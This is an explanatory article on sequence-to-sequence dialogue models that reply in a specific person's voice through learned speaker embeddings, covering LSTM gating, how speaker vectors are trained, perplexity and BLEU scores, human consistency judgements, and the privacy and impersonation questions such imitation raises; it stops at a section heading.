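# Dialogue models that reply in a specific person's voice: speaker embeddings and the risks of imitation

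## How a sequence-to-sequence model writes a reply, and why it has no stable speaker

A dialogue model is a computer program that takes a message in ordinary language and writes a reply. Most dialogue models learn from large collections of conversations between people, and in their basic form they don't write in any particular person's voice. A personalised dialogue model also receives information about one speaker, usually as a user vector, which is a list of numbers that the system derives from the person's writing to represent them. Its replies then reflect some facts about the person and some of their manner of speaking. The person can be anyone who has left enough text behind, including someone who never agreed to the imitation or who has since died. This technique for making chatbots more consistent therefore also raises questions about privacy, impersonation and consent.

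Sequence-to-sequence dialogue models grew out of machine translation and treat a reply as a "translation" of the message before it. Several groups began doing this with neural networks in 2015, as Gao, Galley and Li recount in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018). In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained one such network on film subtitles and another on chats from an IT helpdesk. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) added the first speaker embeddings in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, with one learned vector for each speaker in the training data. Large language models have since overtaken these systems, but they also learn by predicting the next word, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *N-gram Language Models* (2026). The older models show the lack of a stable speaker in its simplest form.

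### Reading the message and writing the reply

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first converts each word into a list of numbers called a word embedding. It looks up the embedding in a table that has one row for every word in its vocabulary (50,000 words in the 2016 system). The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar embeddings.

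A sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder, which reads the message, and a decoder, which writes the reply. The encoder reads one word at a time. After each word, it updates its hidden state, another list of numbers, by combining the previous state with the new word's embedding. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, describe the hidden state as a form of memory, since in principle it can carry information from the first word of a text to the last. When the message ends, the decoder starts writing from the encoder's final state.

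Simple networks of this kind are hard to train on long texts. The correction for a mistake has to travel back through every word that led up to it, and over many steps it tends either to shrink to almost nothing or to grow out of control. The 2015 and 2016 systems therefore used a design called the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word. At word number t:

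cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × lₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here l is the new information from the current word. The input gate i sets how much of it to add, the forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state to keep, and the output gate o sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state h. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose one entry of the old cell state is 2.0 and the matching entry of l is 0.5. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85, which is close to the old value. Because the cell state can change this little at each word, a place name early in a long message can still affect the reply.

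At each step the decoder computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. Scores can be of any size, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "London", "Madrid" and "Texas", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the three results would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder picks a word, takes that word's embedding as its next input, computes new scores, and continues until it picks a special marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply Y to a message X is then the product of the probabilities of its words:

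p(Y|X) = p(y₁|X) × p(y₂|X, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given the message and the part of the reply already written. The easiest way to choose words is greedy search, which takes the most likely word at each step. Beam search keeps multiple unfinished replies (200 in the 2016 system) and ranks them by overall probability, so a promising first word cannot commit the decoder to a poor sentence.

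Training uses the same formula. The network receives millions of real messages with the replies that people gave, and for each word of a real reply it incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to that word. Repeated small adjustments to the embeddings and all the other numbers in the network reduce the total penalty. During training the decoder always receives the correct previous word, even if it would have chosen a different one, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. In use there is no correct reply, so the decoder receives the previous word it chose instead.

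### Perplexity and BLEU

Perplexity, one of two automatic scores used throughout the research on these models, measures how poorly a model predicts text that real people wrote. The perplexity of an n-word reply is the nth root of the inverse of the probability the model gives it. Suppose a person wrote "I live in England" and the model gave the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16 (ignoring the end marker). The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time. The last word was the hardest to predict, and it is the only one that depends on who is speaking. If information about the speaker raised its probability from 1/16 to 1/4, the perplexity would fall to about 2.8.

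Lower perplexity is better, but two models can be compared only if they share a vocabulary and are tested on the same text. Vinyals and Le reported a perplexity of 17 on film subtitles for their network, compared with 28 for an older kind of model that predicts each word from the previous four.

BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002) for judging machine translation, compares generated text with a reference written by a human. It calculates what proportion of the generated single words, pairs, triples and so on also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of these proportions, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "I live in London now" and the model generates "I live in Leeds now", four of the five words match, and so do two of the four pairs ("I live" and "live in"). With words and pairs only, BLEU is the square root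 of 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The usual version also counts sequences of three and four words, and because no four-word sequence matches here, the score is 0. Neither score is much use for judging an imitation, since 0.63 is high for a reply that names the wrong city, and 0 ignores how similar the two sentences are.

A more basic difficulty in open conversation is that a message can have many good replies. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* in which someone suggests going to see a film. The real reply turned this down and proposed something active instead. A model that agreed and mentioned a new film about Turing would get a BLEU score of 0, though its reply would be natural. For replies on Twitter, the rank correlation between the four-word version of BLEU and human ratings was 0.34, compared with 0.95 between two groups of human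 judges. For technical support chats, Liu, Lowe and colleagues found no significant correlation between BLEU and human ratings.

Gao and colleagues object that this test scored replies one at a time, when BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text. They cite an earlier study in which the correlation rose from about 0.1 for single replies to nearly 0.5 for groups of 100. The objection is fair, and it supports using BLEU to help rank two systems over thousands of replies, though the score is weak evidence of the quality of any single reply.

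Even human replies get low absolute scores. On a set of Twitter messages with up to ten reference replies each, Li and colleagues reported 5.82% for their model without speaker information and 6.08% for human replies, which were at a slight disadvantage because they were scored against one fewer reference. Extra references help in general conversation but are hardly usable in a test of personal replies. Li and colleagues kept one reference per message in their speaker experiments because further references would normally have to come from other people, whose personal facts and habits of speech are different.

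### Whose answer the model gives

The variety that keeps BLEU low also affects what the model learns. If the training data contain the question "Where do you live?" 100 times, and 40 people answer London, 35 Texas and 25 Madrid, the total penalty is lowest when the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Although these probabilities fit the training data, greedy search then produces "London" every time, even when the model is replying in place of one of the 60 people who answered differently. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities would not solve the problem, because each reply might then match a different person's answer.

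Li and colleagues call the result a "consensus response" of the people in the data. One of their examples is the question "Are you pregnant?", to which "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer but false for some speakers. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) describes such replies as ones that "average out" the training data. The phrase describes the replies' blandness better than their factual content, because a decoder cannot average London and Texas and has to write one of them.

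The model often gives no specific answer. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of film subtitles and ranked its candidate replies by average log-probability per word. For "How old are you?" the top candidate was "I don't know", at −0.79. "Twenty-five", "Five" and "Eight" scored much lower, at −1.64, −1.66 and −1.71. Evasive replies rank higher because they fit almost any question and appear often in the data, whereas there are many specific answers and each is rare.

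Their remedy was to rank candidate replies by log p(Y|X) − λ log p(Y), which penalizes replies that are likely whatever the message, by an amount set by λ. This criterion, called maximum mutual information, made replies more varied and specific, but it doesn't give the model a stable speaker. When the model is asked its age, the criterion may rank "Twenty-five" above "I don't know", but it contains no information about whether the speaker is twenty-five or eight.

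The lack of a stable speaker becomes obvious once a model gives specific answers. Li and colleagues asked a series of personal questions of a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It answered "Where do you live now?" with Los Angeles, but gave Madrid when asked which city it lived in and England when asked which country. It gave its age as 16 and then 18, and its college subject as psychology and then English literature. Vinyals and Le had found the same fault in their own model, which answered that it was a lawyer when they asked about its job and a doctor when they asked what it did.

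This happens because the formula for p(Y|X) contains the message and the words of the reply so far, but no term for the person speaking. A small change in the message's wording changes the encoder's final state, which shifts the probabilities and makes another group's answer the most probable. Earlier replies can keep later ones consistent only if the developer includes them in the input.

Vinyals and Le attribute the inconsistency to the simplicity of their model and data. Gao and colleagues favour the training data as the main cause, because the conversations come from many speakers, which makes "23", "27" and "40" all valid answers to a question about age. The second explanation seems stronger for facts like this. A better network that reads the whole conversation may avoid contradicting itself, but if it learns from the same unlabelled conversations, it still has no basis for choosing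 which speaker's age to give, so its answers might be consistent without describing any particular person.

### Invented characters, categories and real people

Researchers often say these models lack a persona, a word with at least three uses. Sometimes it means a written description of an invented character. Gao and colleagues describe the Persona-Chat dataset, for which each paid volunteer received a character defined by five facts and tried to stay in that role while chatting. A reply is then right if it fits the description. Elsewhere a persona is a category, such as an age group or the residents of a country, and a reply is right if it is typical of that group.

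The subject here is the third use, in which the persona is a real individual known from their text. This use has a much stricter standard, since a reply can be consistent and typical of people of the same age and country, yet still be something this person would never write. In practice the uses overlap. A model that has picked up someone's British spelling may answer "England" when asked where they live, even if they live in Cardiff, because it is guessing from what is typical of people who spell that way. Li and colleagues define a persona as the character that an artificial agent plays in conversation, made up of background facts, language behaviour and style of interaction. That definition would also cover invented characters, but the speakers in their main experiment were 74,003 real Twitter users.

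## How a speaker embedding is learned and fed into the decoder

In the Speaker Model, Li and colleagues added a term for the speaker to p(Y|X). They gave each of their 74,003 Twitter users a speaker embedding v, and the decoder receives the embedding of the user it is meant to reply as. The network then computes p(R|M, v), the probability of a reply R given the message M and the speaker's vector. The encoder is unchanged, so it processes a message the same way regardless of who will answer.

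### From a speaker's number to the gates

*Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li's public code for the model, gives "2 45 43 6|1 123 45" as a sample line of training data. The 2 identifies the addressee, who wrote the message, and the 1 identifies the speaker, who replied. The other numbers stand for words. The program uses the speaker's number to look up a row in a table, as it does for word embeddings, and that row is the speaker embedding vᵢ.

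The 2016 networks had 1,000 hidden cells in each layer. The decoder's previous hidden state hₜ₋₁, the current word's embedding eₜ and the speaker embedding vᵢ therefore each contain K = 1,000 numbers. At every step the decoder joins the three lists end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix W, a rectangular grid of weights:

(iₜ, fₜ, oₜ, lₜ) = (σ, σ, σ, tanh) applied to W · [hₜ₋₁, eₜ, vᵢ]

W has 4K rows and 3K columns (4,000 by 3,000), so the product is a list of 4,000 numbers. The sigmoid function σ maps the first 3,000 to values between 0 and 1, which form the input gate iₜ, the forget gate fₜ and the output gate oₜ, with 1,000 numbers each. The last 1,000 pass through tanh and become the new information lₜ. (The i in vᵢ is the speaker's number and is unrelated to the input gate.) The gates and lₜ then update the cell state and the hidden state as in an ordinary LSTM. Without a speaker,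 W would have 2K columns. The additional 1,000 columns hold 4 million weights, which all speakers share.

Because W multiplies the whole list, the speaker's vector affects every gate. Suppose the previous state and the current word give one entry of the input gate a sum of 0, which σ turns into 0.5. If one speaker's vector adds 2 to the sum, the gate opens to 0.88, and if another's adds −2, it closes to 0.12. The same word then changes the cell state much more for the first speaker than for the second. The vector also changes lₜ, the information that the input gate lets through. It affects how long earlier information lasts through the forget gate, and how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state through the output gate. The decoder uses the hidden state to score the next word.

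The decoder receives the message only once, as its starting state. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the dissertation of Jiwei Li, lead author of the 2016 paper, notes that each new word of the reply dilutes the message's influence. The decoder receives the speaker's vector again at every word, so the vector's influence doesn't fade in this way.

The speaker's vector also influences the decoder in a rather rigid way. Jaech and Ostendorf (2017), in *Low-Rank RNN Adaptation for Context-Aware Language Modeling*, point out that the multiplication splits into two parts, one for the hidden state and the word and one for the added vector. Since vᵢ is constant throughout a reply, its part is the same 4,000 numbers at every word. These numbers can push the gates up or down, but they can't change the weights by which the decoder combines a word with what came before. Jaech and Ostendorf therefore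 built a version in which the vector alters those weights too, and *Personalized Language Model for Query Auto-Completion* (2018) applied it to individual users. On hotel reviews, where the vector stood for the hotel and the star rating, constant shifts lowered perplexity from 51.6 to 48.3, and adjustable weights lowered it to 48.2. On encyclopedia entries of 14 kinds, constant shifts lowered it from 44.1 to 39.5, and adjustable weights lowered it to 37.7. The constant shift accounted for most of the improvement in both tests, though neither involved individual people.

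### Learning the vector from prediction errors

Li and colleagues trained the speaker vectors on the replies alone, without labels for traits such as being British or 18 years old. They say that labelling such traits would have been tremendously expensive. Each speaker's row starts as random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The network then predicts each word of a real reply and incurs the usual penalty of −log p. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the penalty to calculate whether raising or lowering each number that contributed to the prediction would reduce it. These numbers include the speaker's row, which is adjusted slightly to reduce the penalty. The rows of people who took no part in the example stay the same, while the shared weights change on every example.

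A much simplified model shows the arithmetic. It has a vocabulary of two words, "england" and "u.s.", and a speaker vector of two numbers, which acts directly on the word scores instead of going through the gates. (Jaech and Ostendorf tested this shortcut at full size, and on the hotel reviews it reached a perplexity of 48.8, close to the 48.3 of the fuller method.)

Suppose someone asks where the speaker lives, and the shared part of the network gives "england" a score of 1.0 and "u.s." a score of 1.6. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so a model without a speaker vector would answer "u.s." A model with one adds the dot product of the speaker's vector and (1.2, 0.6) to the first score, and the dot product of the speaker's vector and (−0.6, 0.2) to the second. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. If the speaker's vector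 is (1.0, 0.5), the model adds 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 to the score for "england" and −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5 to the score for "u.s."

A new speaker begins, for simplicity, at (0, 0). In the training data this person answered "england", which had a probability of only 0.354. The best direction in which to move the vector is the difference between the two weight lists, (1.2, 0.6) − (−0.6, 0.2) = (1.8, 0.4). Its length depends on how far the prediction fell short, 1 − 0.354 = 0.646. With a step size of 0.5:

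new v = (0, 0) + 0.5 × 0.646 × (1.8, 0.4) ≈ (0.58, 0.13)

That step raises the probability of "england" to 0.62. A second identical answer would move the vector only about 60% as far, because the prediction error is now smaller.

| Speaker's vector | Score of "england" | Score of "u.s." | Probability of "england" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), before training | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| (0.58, 0.13), after one step | 1.77 | 1.28 | 0.62 |
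| (1.0, 0.5), a trained speaker | 2.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| (0.9, 0.6), a neighbour | 2.44 | 1.18 | 0.78 |

In the real model, training would also change the lists (1.2, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2). Each speaker averaged 92 conversational turns over six months of 2012. Li and colleagues made 14 training passes through the data, which took about a month on one graphics processor.

Using the vector reduces the penalty only as far as it improves the network's predictions. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) revived the idea of one freely learned vector per person for a large language model. They warn that such a system can settle on a single generic setting for everyone, so they added a second penalty, which the Speaker Model lacks. It applies unless a person's own vector predicts their text better than someone else's vector does, by a fixed margin.

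### Answering a question the speaker was never asked

The last two rows of the table show how the model can usefully guess an answer a speaker never gave from what similar speakers said. Suppose speaker i, at (1.0, 0.5), once told someone they lived in England. Speaker j, at (0.9, 0.6), never mentioned where they live, but uses British spellings and talks about the same football clubs as i. Training on these replies moved j's vector close to i's. The same weights turn both vectors into a high score for "england", so the model gives j a 0.78 probability of answering "england". Li and colleagues describe the same situation with two speakers who sound distinctly British, only one of whom has ever said "in the UK".

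This makes the model much more useful, since few people state their age, job and home town in 92 turns of conversation. However, j's answer is a guess based on similar people. If j grew up in Leeds and moved to Texas, the calculation is the same and the answer is wrong. The output also doesn't show how much evidence there is about each speaker, since j's 0.78 is almost the same as the 0.80 for i, who did answer the question. Even for i, the network stores only the answer's small effect on the vector and the shared weights, mixed with the effects of all the other replies.

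Li and colleagues printed replies for ten randomly chosen users. When asked about its home town, the model without a speaker vector said it was born in Canada. With the users' vectors, the answers included England, Manchester, Liverpool, Texas and LA. For the "Texas" user, the model also said it had Mexican food for dinner, and for the "England" user it said "spag bol", British slang for spaghetti bolognese. These replies fit together well, but Li and colleagues did not check them against the users' real lives, so the vectors may have captured the individual users or only their regions. They also noticed that the training data seemed to be biased towards British users.

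The shared part of the network can also outweigh the speaker's vector. For another user, the model answered that they lived in Indonesia and, when asked for the city, in Jakarta. But it answered "Where are you from?" with "England, you?", probably because that wording gives "England" such a high score that the user's vector can't change the answer. Li and colleagues call the model a "trade-off" between a personal model and a general one.

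### Replying to a particular person

People write differently to a sister, a manager and a stranger, and the Speaker Model has the same vector for all three. The Speaker-Addressee Model replaces it with a vector for the pair. If i is replying to j:

Vᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁ · vᵢ + W₂ · vⱼ)

W₁ and W₂ are K-by-K matrices with a million weights each. (The published equation misprints vⱼ as v₂.) Vᵢⱼ then replaces vᵢ in the gate equation. Because W₁ and W₂ differ, the vector for i writing to j differs from the vector for j writing to i. The model doesn't need to store a separate vector for each pair, which matters because 74,003 people make almost 5.5 billion ordered pairs. Two people who have never exchanged a message still get a vector, and any conversations between similar people have shaped it.

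Psychologists have studied this kind of adjustment for decades under the name of communication accommodation, and suggest that people adapt to make communication more efficient, to win approval or to maintain a positive identity in the other person's eyes. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, looked for accommodation in 215,000 Twitter conversations between 2,200 pairs of users. They counted words that have little to do with the topic, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Because friends may write alike anyway, the researchers measured each pair separately and used the order of the messages, since a person can adapt to a message only after receiving it. They found that users did adapt, often unequally. Both partners tended to adapt their use of "I" and "me", but with prepositions it was more often one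 partner who followed the other.

The more recent *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared first messages and replies by 1,109 people on email lists and found no meaningful shift in the replies towards the style of the person addressed. The replies were also slightly easier to attribute to their real author than the first messages. These results are compatible with those of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, who measured small echoes of one message in the next rather than overall style, and in a less formal setting. Neither study directly tested whether a person's writing differs in a stable way from one addressee to another, which the Speaker-Addressee Model depends on. For example, someone may be gentler with a sister than with a colleague without sounding like either of them. Because Vᵢⱼ is the same in every conversation between two people, it can represent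 a stable relationship, but any adjustment to the latest message has to come from the encoder.

The Twitter data recorded only who wrote each reply, so Li and colleagues trained the Speaker-Addressee Model on scripts from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. They were motivated by examples like Ross in *Friends*, who talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. In response to "Do you love me?", the trained model often included the addressee's name, as in "Of course, I love you, Emily." It scored almost the same as the Speaker Model. Li and colleagues suspect that there were too few scripts, so the test leaves open how well the method would work for real people.

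### Choosing among candidate replies

Once the decoder has the speaker's vector, it still has to choose a reply. Suppose the most likely first word is "I", with a probability of 0.6, but the most probable reply that begins with "I" has an overall probability of 0.18. "England" has a probability of 0.4 as a first word, and if the end marker follows with a probability of 0.7, the complete reply has a probability of 0.28. Greedy search keeps only the most likely word at each step, so it starts with "I" and misses the better reply. Beam search keeps both beginnings. At each step, the program extends each of its 200 unfinished replies with the 200 most likely next words, which makes 40,000 candidates. It moves the candidates that end with the end marker to a list of finished replies, keeps the 200 most probable of the rest and continues, up to a limit of 20 words.

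Many of the most probable finished replies are bland ones like "I don't know". The program therefore ranks the list again by a second formula:

log p(R|M, v) + λ log p(M|R) + γ|R|

The first term is the probability of the reply for this speaker. The second contains p(M|R), the probability of the message given the reply, and λ sets its weight. The third adds a bonus or penalty γ for each of the reply's |R| words.

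The second term looks backwards, but it follows from the mutual-information criterion, log p(R|M) − λ log p(R). By Bayes' theorem, log p(R) = log p(R|M) + log p(M) − log p(M|R). Putting this into the criterion gives:

(1 − λ) log p(R|M) + λ log p(M|R) − λ log p(M)

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it can't affect the ranking. Dividing the rest by 1 − λ doesn't affect it either, and leaves a single weight on the second term. In their earlier work on bland replies, Li and colleagues used both forms. Subtracting log p(R) directly also penalised fluent sentences, and some ungrammatical ones ranked highest. The version with p(M|R) avoids this because it ranks only replies that already have a high probability under the decoder.

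Suppose the message is "How old are you?" and λ is 0.5. With invented numbers, "I don't know" has a log-probability of −3 as a reply, and "I'm 18" has −5. But "I don't know" could answer thousands of questions, so the log-probability of this message given that reply is only −12, compared with −6 for "I'm 18". Ignoring length, "I don't know" scores −3 + 0.5 × (−12) = −9 and "I'm 18" scores −5 + 0.5 × (−6) = −8, so the more specific answer ranks higher.

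A second network, trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped, computes p(M|R). It needs a complete reply, so the formula ranks finished replies instead of guiding the search. The choice is therefore limited to the replies beam search has found, which, according to *Teaching Machines to Converse*, often differ only in punctuation or small changes of word form. To keep more replies with different beginnings, the dissertation ranks the extensions of each unfinished reply and penalises lower-ranked ones more. Gao and colleagues conclude that reranking often reduces blandness without removing it.

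Another weakness of the formula for imitating a person is that the swapped network receives no information about the speaker. It can predict the question about equally well from "I'm 18" or "I'm 40", so only the first term can favour the right age. The second term may even make the imitation worse. If a person really does answer most questions with "dunno", the formula penalises that bland style as if it were a fault in the model. Li and colleagues also chose λ and γ to maximise BLEU over a set of conversations from all the users, so the balance between personal and specific replies is the same for everyone.

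### What one vector mixes together

Li and colleagues list dialect, register (how formal the language is), age, gender and personal information among the things a speaker embedding may contain. Gao and colleagues add favourite topics, since speakers with similar vectors may share a way of writing or just an interest in sport. None of these traits has its own place among the vector's 1,000 numbers. Every word of a reply, whether "England", "colour" or "lol", produces the same kind of penalty, which adjusts the same vector. Training separates two traits only if separating them makes the next word easier to predict.

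Correcting one fact about a speaker can also change other parts of how the model imitates them. In the two-number example, suppose the neighbour at (0.9, 0.6) does live in Texas and finally says so. One training step of the same size as before moves the vector to about (0.20, 0.44) and lowers the probability of "england" from 0.78 to 0.48, which is an improvement. But if the first number also raises the score of "spag bol", the model becomes less likely to use that phrase too, even though a British person who moves to Texas may still say it. With 1,000 numbers, there is room to represent home and dialect in separate directions, and a network trained on dialogue from many British people abroad may well learn to do so. If home and dialect nearly always go together in the data, training does little to separate them.

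A related difficulty is that people choose which conversations they join. Someone who mostly replies to messages about football will use football words partly because of the messages and partly because of who they are, and the network can't easily separate the two influences. Gao and colleagues describe a system that chooses among 2.1 billion existing replies. Its designers met this problem and added further training penalties, for example for predicting a reply from its author alone. This made the author vectors more distinctive, but a distinctive vector can still mix an author's style with their interests.

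Cho and Cheong studied speaker vectors learned from people's posts without any personality labels. They compared the vectors with people's self-reported results, taken from a forum, on the four scales of the Myers-Briggs typology, a popular but scientifically weak personality test. For each scale, a simple classifier was given the vectors of two people it had not seen, one from each end of the scale. It ranked them correctly between 64% and 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But none of the ten directions in which the vectors varied most had a significant correlation with any scale. The vectors therefore held information about the traits, but the traits were not among the main differences between people, and finding them required labels that the training never used. Cho and Cheong caution that the classifiers they used to score the model's written answers may partly respond to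 topic or vocabulary rather than personality.

Researchers working on authorship identification have tried much harder to isolate style, with limited success. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) observes that a single encoder typically mixes style and content, and uses two encoders with an extra training objective to keep them apart. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tested whether existing embeddings designed to hold only style also revealed if a text was about food or drink and if its adjectives were positive or negative. It found that they still contained a large amount of content information. According to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), it is an open question whether style and content can be separated at all. The speaker embeddings of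 2016 were trained without any objective for separating them, so they very likely mix the two.

One vector may not be enough to represent how one person writes. Yadav and colleagues modelled the styles of 40,000 authors from Reddit, Wikipedia, email lists and novels, grouping each author's documents by style into up to seven clusters. One cluster was enough for 21% of the authors, 61% needed two to four, and 18% needed five or more. Reddit users who wrote in many communities were harder to recognise than those who kept to a few. Some of the clusters may reflect topic, since the researchers acknowledge that no method removes it completely, and their results got worse on communities that the author models had not covered. The finding doesn't transfer directly to the Speaker Model, whose decoder combines the vector with the message and could in principle write in one style about work and another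 about football. But the decoder has to learn to produce both styles from the same 1,000 numbers, and where it can't, it will probably produce a compromise between them.

### The cost of storing 74,003 people

With 1,000 numbers per speaker, the speaker table contains 74,003,000 numbers. At the usual four bytes per number, each speaker's vector takes up 4 kilobytes and the whole table about 296 megabytes. With 512 numbers per vector, the default in Li's public code, the table would take up about 152 megabytes. Either version would fit on an ordinary phone, but the larger one is a big part of the model. The word table, with 50,000 words of 1,000 numbers each, is a third smaller, and the eight LSTM layers would have 64 million weights in total without the speaker columns.

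Training a separate network for each person would mean learning over a hundred million numbers per person, and 92 turns of conversation are far too few for that. Jaech and Ostendorf likewise reject separate models because they fail when there are many contexts and little text for each. The Speaker Model instead learns English and conversation from all 74,003 people together and needs only one table row for each. The table covers only people in the training data, so anyone else has no vector until further training or some other method supplies one.

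## How personalised models compare with the same model without a speaker

To measure what the speaker embeddings added, Li and colleagues also trained a baseline on the same conversations without speaker numbers. They collected Twitter conversations from the first half of 2012 and kept users who conversed often. That left 74,003 people and 24.7 million exchanges, each made up of a message, what came before it and the reply. This is about 334 exchanges per person, but they report an average of 92 conversational turns and don't explain the difference. For tuning and testing, they sampled 12,000 conversations that the same people had between July and September. The experiments therefore measure how well a model predicts new replies from people it already has embeddings for.

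### The 2016 scores

The scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* were too short to learn conversation from, so Li and colleagues first trained the network on 60 to 70 million lines of film subtitles and then on the scripts.

| Test | No speaker | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92% | 1.12% | – |
| Twitter, BLEU after reranking | 1.41% | 1.66% | – |
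| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| Television, BLEU after reranking | 1.70% | 1.90% | 1.88% |

On Twitter, adding the speaker's vector lowered perplexity by 10.6%, from 47.2 to 42.2. The typical probability of a word in a real reply rose from about 1 in 47 to 1 in 42, a gain of ln(47.2/42.2) ≈ 0.11 nats per word (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Over a ten-word reply, the gain adds up to 1.12 nats, which makes the real reply about three times as probable.

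The average gain could come from small improvements on every word or from large improvements on a few words that depend heavily on the speaker. If the speaker vector makes "England" four times as likely, its log-probability rises by 1.39 nats, so one such word in every twelve would account for the whole improvement.

On Twitter, adding speaker vectors raised BLEU by 21.7% without reranking. With reranking, the paper reports a gain of 11.7%, but the scores it lists rise from 1.41% to 1.66%, which is a gain of 17.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the vectors help less once reranking has removed the bland replies. With the corrected figure, this is still true of the relative gain, but the absolute gain was slightly larger with reranking (0.25 points) than without it (0.20).

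Reranking alone raised the baseline from 0.92% to 1.41%, more than twice the gain from the speaker's vector. The swapped network has no speaker input, so this larger improvement did not come from imitating a particular person.

The television results are similar, but with smaller improvements in perplexity. Adding the addressee lowered perplexity by a further 0.4 and barely changed BLEU. Li and colleagues describe their own gains as "not spectacular". They report one figure per model, without margins of error or repeated training runs, so BLEU scores as close as 1.90% and 1.88% cannot be reliably ranked.

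### What the human judges compared

Li and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to judge the Twitter model. The researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" Answering "England" and "London" would be consistent, but "UK" and "Chicago" would not. For each pair, they generated answers for 20 randomly chosen speakers, which made 480 comparisons with the reranked baseline. Five judges saw both systems' answers in random order and scored which was more consistent, from −2 to 2.

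After the researchers averaged the scores and dropped ties, the Speaker Model was preferred in 56.7% of cases. It was clearly preferred in 6.1% of cases and the baseline in 1.6%, or at most 29 and 8 of the 480 comparisons. The judges therefore saw little or no difference in most cases.

The paper doesn't report the number of ties. The margin of error on the 56.7% would be about 4 percentage points either way if there were no ties, and about 6 if half the comparisons were ties. Both margins are probably too narrow, because the baseline has no speaker input and so presumably gave the same two answers in all 20 comparisons for a question pair. If those answers happened to be inconsistent, such as "Madrid" and "England", the Speaker Model would have had an advantage in all 20.

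The judges rated consistency but could not rate likeness to the real user. Li and colleagues explain that crowdworkers could not be expected to know facts about Twitter users who weren't public figures. In one of the examples they print, the answers are perfectly consistent. However the question is worded, the speaker is from England, lives in London, studied business and is 18. A program could do very well in this test by giving these answers for all 74,003 users, even though they would be wrong for nearly all of them.

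Some speakers' answers were also inconsistent. The user whom the model placed in Jakarta but said was from England answered "Business" when asked for their major and "Psychology" when asked what they studied in college. At least one of two contradictory answers like these must be wrong, unless the person changed course, but consistent answers can be wrong too.

### The right topic in the wrong voice

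BLEU does at least compare the output with something the person really wrote. But most of the words in a reply depend on the topic, and the few that carry the person's voice count no more than the rest. Suppose someone is asked about dinner and really answered:

"had fish and chips tonight lol"

One model generates "one had fish and chips tonight", which sounds nothing like the person it is meant to imitate. Five of its six words match the person's actual reply, as do four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. These proportions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of that gives a BLEU score of 0.76. A second model generates "just had a chippy tea lol", using a northern English term for the same meal that the person uses all the time. Only "had" and "lol" match, and no pairs do, so the score is 0.

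The second reply might be the better imitation, but BLEU scores it against the one recorded reply, as if that were the only correct answer. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) criticises word-overlap scores in general for this, and adds that newer scores based on similarity of meaning also fail to capture what is specific to a user.

BLEU is somewhat sensitive to voice, though. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) used it to score two texts against a sample of an author's writing, where one of the two was by the same author. BLEU scored the author's text higher 86.9% of the time when the other text was a different kind of writing, and 70.0% of the time when it was the same kind of writing by someone else. Guessing would give 50%. Some of that success probably comes from authors returning to the same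 subjects.

The test most relevant to imitation compared two texts written by a language model, only one of them with a sample of the author's prose to follow. BLEU scored that text higher 63.1% of the time, and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, chose it 67.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Most of these texts were hundreds of words long, so a single tweet would give either method far less text to assess.

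### Scores for a user's language

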